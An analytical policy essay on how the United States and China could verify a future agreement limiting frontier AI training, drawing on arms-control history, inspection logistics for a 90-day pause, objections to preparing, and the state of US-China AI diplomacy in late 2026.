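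The UN inspectorate for Iraq used a long wait to prepare. The Security Council created it in December 1999, and it recruited and trained staff for almost three years while Iraq refused to admit them. Inspections began 19 days after the Council passed a new resolution in November 2002. RFE/RL reports that Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA negotiator, is almost certain the agency already has a list of the places in Iran that its inspectors would visit first.

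Legal authority for inspections is easy to forget because it involves no equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that let foreign inspectors into American chemical companies until October 1998, and inspections began only in 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a power the convention does not grant. Private companies own most American data centers, so an AI agreement would need a similar law, and opponents could weaken it by adding the same power of refusal.

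Definitions cause trouble even in modest agreements. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the planned US-China channel for AI "incidents" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A limit on training would raise harder questions for negotiators, such as whether a run that pauses for a month and resumes is one run or two, and whether compute spent on generating training data counts toward the limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, addresses part of this problem by examining how broad goals can become concrete, checkable claims.

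A channel for disputed findings lets governments argue in private before they make accusations. Washington and Moscow set up a standing commission for this purpose in 1972, and it discussed compliance with the first limits on nuclear missiles. A hotline is for emergencies and can be ready sooner. The two governments agreed on their first hotline in June 1963 and were using it by the end of August. The US-China AI channel is also for emergencies, so a verifier who suspected a warehouse in Shenzhen would need a separate channel for disputed findings.

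Rehearsals could supply the rates of misses and false alarms that every estimate of detection lacks. An organizer could hide 1,000 chips in one of several hundred warehouses, let a team search with satellite images, utility data and customs records, and count its misses and false alarms. IFP proposes a similar exercise for monitoring technology, in which teams would run small clusters, sign mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Realistic rehearsals take time to prepare. The test-ban organization's 2014 exercise in Jordan, in which inspectors searched for signs of a simulated explosion, took four years to prepare and cost about $10 million.

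### Who should go first

Current proposals differ mainly on whether a government should prepare alone, experts should prepare together, or somebody should write the treaty first.

IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help. It reasons that meters and inspectors at declared sites are worth little if the rival may have a large undeclared data center. The agencies would combine spies, intercepts, visible and infrared images, and chip supply data, much as they track nuclear material to support the IAEA. The recommendation does not include a budget, a deadline or the size of site that the agencies should be able to find. Without such a target, Congress could not tell whether the program was working.

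Panda and McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, propose an "expert verification exchange" and urge researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They argue that AI researchers and nuclear specialists should talk more, because even good technical work can fail when diplomats have to turn it into an agreement and lasting institutions. They also warn AI researchers not to confuse two models of verification. The IAEA checks what happens inside a state that has promised to keep its nuclear program peaceful, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other. A US-China agreement would be the second kind, and the inspectors would probably be American and Chinese officials rather than international civil servants.

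Unofficial experts have started monitoring before governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismographs near the Soviet nuclear test site, two years before the American and Soviet governments measured each other's explosions.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have already drafted a treaty to limit AI development. In its final form, it would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. They accept that governments will not adopt it soon, so they add a staged plan for getting from today's conditions to the full agreement and list immediate steps for different actors. They want the text ready because leaders who suddenly decide to act will need something to negotiate over. They also expect delay to make verification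 harder as chips spread and the supply chain becomes less concentrated. The plan's weakness is that a government willing to accept a chip registry might refuse it if it were presented as the first stage of a ban on superintelligence.

The three approaches are more compatible than their sponsors' aims, and all three would benefit from a registry and an image archive. Some preparations that look unilateral could also be made jointly, and IFP itself recommends that American and Chinese officials use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification tools they would accept.

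### The first weeks after an agreement

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster, and the American and Chinese leaders agree within days to stop developing more capable models for 90 days. Since inspectors could not tell what a running chip was computing, the governments would have to seal the chips that companies use for development and leave the ones that serve customers running. This would switch off more than half of the leading companies' compute, since IFP reports that they now use more of it to develop new models than to sell current ones.

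| Time | Action | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Both governments forbid companies to move chips or delete records, and exchange lists of large sites | Emergency orders and export powers |
| Days 2–7 | Operators shut down development halls, largest sites first | Utility meters, thermal and ordinary satellite images |
| Days 5–14 | The first foreign inspectors arrive, watch the exits, and seal racks and switches | Seals, cameras, serial number lists |
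| Weeks 3–4 | Inspectors reach the remaining large sites and question staff | Interviews, power logs, sales records |
| Months 2–3 | Inspectors visit undeclared buildings that any source has made suspicious | Intelligence tips, archived images, short-notice visits |

The largest sites come first because they could finish a forbidden run soonest. Inspectors who arrive after the shutdown could not test the chips without power. They could choose a few servers for the operator to restart, check those, and then seal the rack.

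Sending four inspectors to each of 100 sites for a week would take 400 person-weeks, or 100 people for four weeks. Keeping one guard at an exit of every site around the clock would take another 500 people. BIS has far too few officers for this, so both governments would have to borrow people from nuclear agencies, customs services and the cloud companies themselves. Engineers from rival companies would quickly notice anything odd, but they would also be well placed to steal secrets.

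AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors, with company records and the right to question employees, could make it extremely difficult to run an unapproved training job unnoticed. That is plausible for a declared data center with a large staff, but it has little bearing on undeclared buildings, none of which the inspectors would have seen after four weeks. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviews Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris expects a sudden deal of this kind after a deadly accident, but he thinks the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

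The two views conflict less than they seem to. During a 90-day halt, the main danger is that a known giant cluster keeps working, which meters and seals can largely prevent. Over several years, the main danger becomes work at hidden sites, and confidence would depend on how good the inventory was on the first day.

### The case against preparing

One objection to preparation is that it will look hostile, because a map of a rival's data centers is as useful for planning sabotage or air strikes as it is for inspections. IFP's proposals do little to reassure Beijing, since the same report recommends tighter export controls that could raise the American compute advantage over China from about 10 times to more than 100 times. Each side already spies on the other and researchers publish maps of the largest sites, which partly answers the objection, but secret monitoring gives the rival no assurance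 in return. The Joint Verification Experiment gave both sides assurance by letting each see exactly what the other could measure. Joint rehearsals would therefore be a sensible companion to any unilateral program.

Some Chinese researchers already argue for outside checks. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article by Dong published by Tsinghua University's security center, calls for tests that third parties can repeat and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong's proposals concern the safety of released models and would not reveal a secret data center, but they make it harder to dismiss verification as a purely American project.

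A second worry is that a government that knows the location of every large cluster could misuse this knowledge at home, by favoring friendly companies or shutting down a critic's cluster. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who also wrote the IFP report, make this one of their five tests for any policy in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and they remain unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. A registry limited to sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover perhaps a few thousand buildings, nearly all belonging to large companies. Starting there and giving the law an expiry date would remove much of the danger, but would do nothing about secret intelligence programs, which the public cannot inspect.

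The most common objection is that there will never be a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task and should come before international frameworks.

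Chan may well be right about a formal treaty. But Harris expects a hurried deal between presidents, which would leave no time to train anyone, so there is reason to prepare beforehand. Several preparations would also be useful without any agreement. A registry would help to catch smugglers, and images and agents would show a government how far ahead its rival was. Monitoring can have unexpected uses too, as when the Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions, discovered gamma-ray bursts from distant parts of the universe. Trained data center inspectors and a commission for disputes have fewer other uses, so a cautious government could keep those small until talks became serious.

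The funding needed is also modest. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US agency that tests AI models, and proposes that it lead the work on verification technology. A year's funding at that level would buy about 2,800 H100 chips, fewer than a single mid-sized data center holds.

Technical talks can also become a substitute for a decision. The Group of Scientific Experts met for 18 years before negotiations on a full nuclear test ban began, and governments that disliked the ban could point to the group's unfinished work as a reason to wait. Nobody can show how much delay this caused. An AI verification program could limit the risk by publishing a target date for each tool, so that a government that missed one would have to explain why.

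### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but about accidents and misuse rather than limits on development. At their meeting in Washington in September, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that they would speed up work on military crisis communications. In mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operating, and communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

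The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how conventional methods could do so, because satellite images and chip counts don't show who approved an order.

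The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes more ambitious proposals from a long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy. Participants also proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

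Wider tensions between the United States and China could interrupt all of this. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and political change in Washington as further strains. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

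American policy currently favors voluntary commitments at home and controls on technology abroad. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report published by iDNES.cz in early December, describes an accord that AI companies signed with Trump in late September and that he called morally binding. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee that will judge compliance should meet by 31 January 2027. The accord gives foreign governments no right to check anything, though auditors who learn to inspect AI companies could later train treaty inspectors.

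On 15 November the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on AI supply chains that includes a promise to cooperate against smuggling. The partners include South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Singapore, a frequent transit point for diverted servers. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign, so the group could not by itself count chips at the most useful points. China's foreign ministry criticized closed and exclusive groupings in response.

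The United Nations' work on verification remains advisory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded in June 2025 that developers' own reports cannot replace outside verification. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarizes the Board's advice as an incremental approach that starts with tracking compute. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue in August 2025, but gave neither the power to inspect and limited both to non-military AI.

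Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month, wants to go further. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude an international AI "pact" at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Few people know what it would contain, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it.

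Before it could take part in verification, China's government would also have to settle which body evaluates the risks of frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that none has clear authority to do this. It estimates that the two countries will need at least one to two years to build a working arrangement of expert channels and political oversight, rather than a single treaty. Counting from the November talks, that would be late 2027 or 2028, around the time OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher (March 2028).
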